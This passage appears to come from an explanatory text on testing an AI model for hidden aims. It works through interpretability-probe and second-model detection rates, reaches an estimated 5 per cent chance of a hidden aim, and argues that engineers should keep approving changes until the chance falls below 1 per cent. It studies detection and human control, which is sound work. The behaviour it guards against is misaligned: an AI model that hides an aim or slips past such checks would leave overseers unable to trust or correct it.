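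Suppose the probe finds 14 of the 20 planted aims and the second model still catches most of them, but also raises alarms about 12 of the 20 harmless copies. That supports the interpretability team and puts the chance of a hidden aim at about 5 per cent. The company still shouldn't restore full control, and the engineers should keep approving the changes until the chance is below 1 per cent. Getting there would take further evidence, independent of both tests, that is about five times as likely if the model is harmless as if it has a hidden aim.
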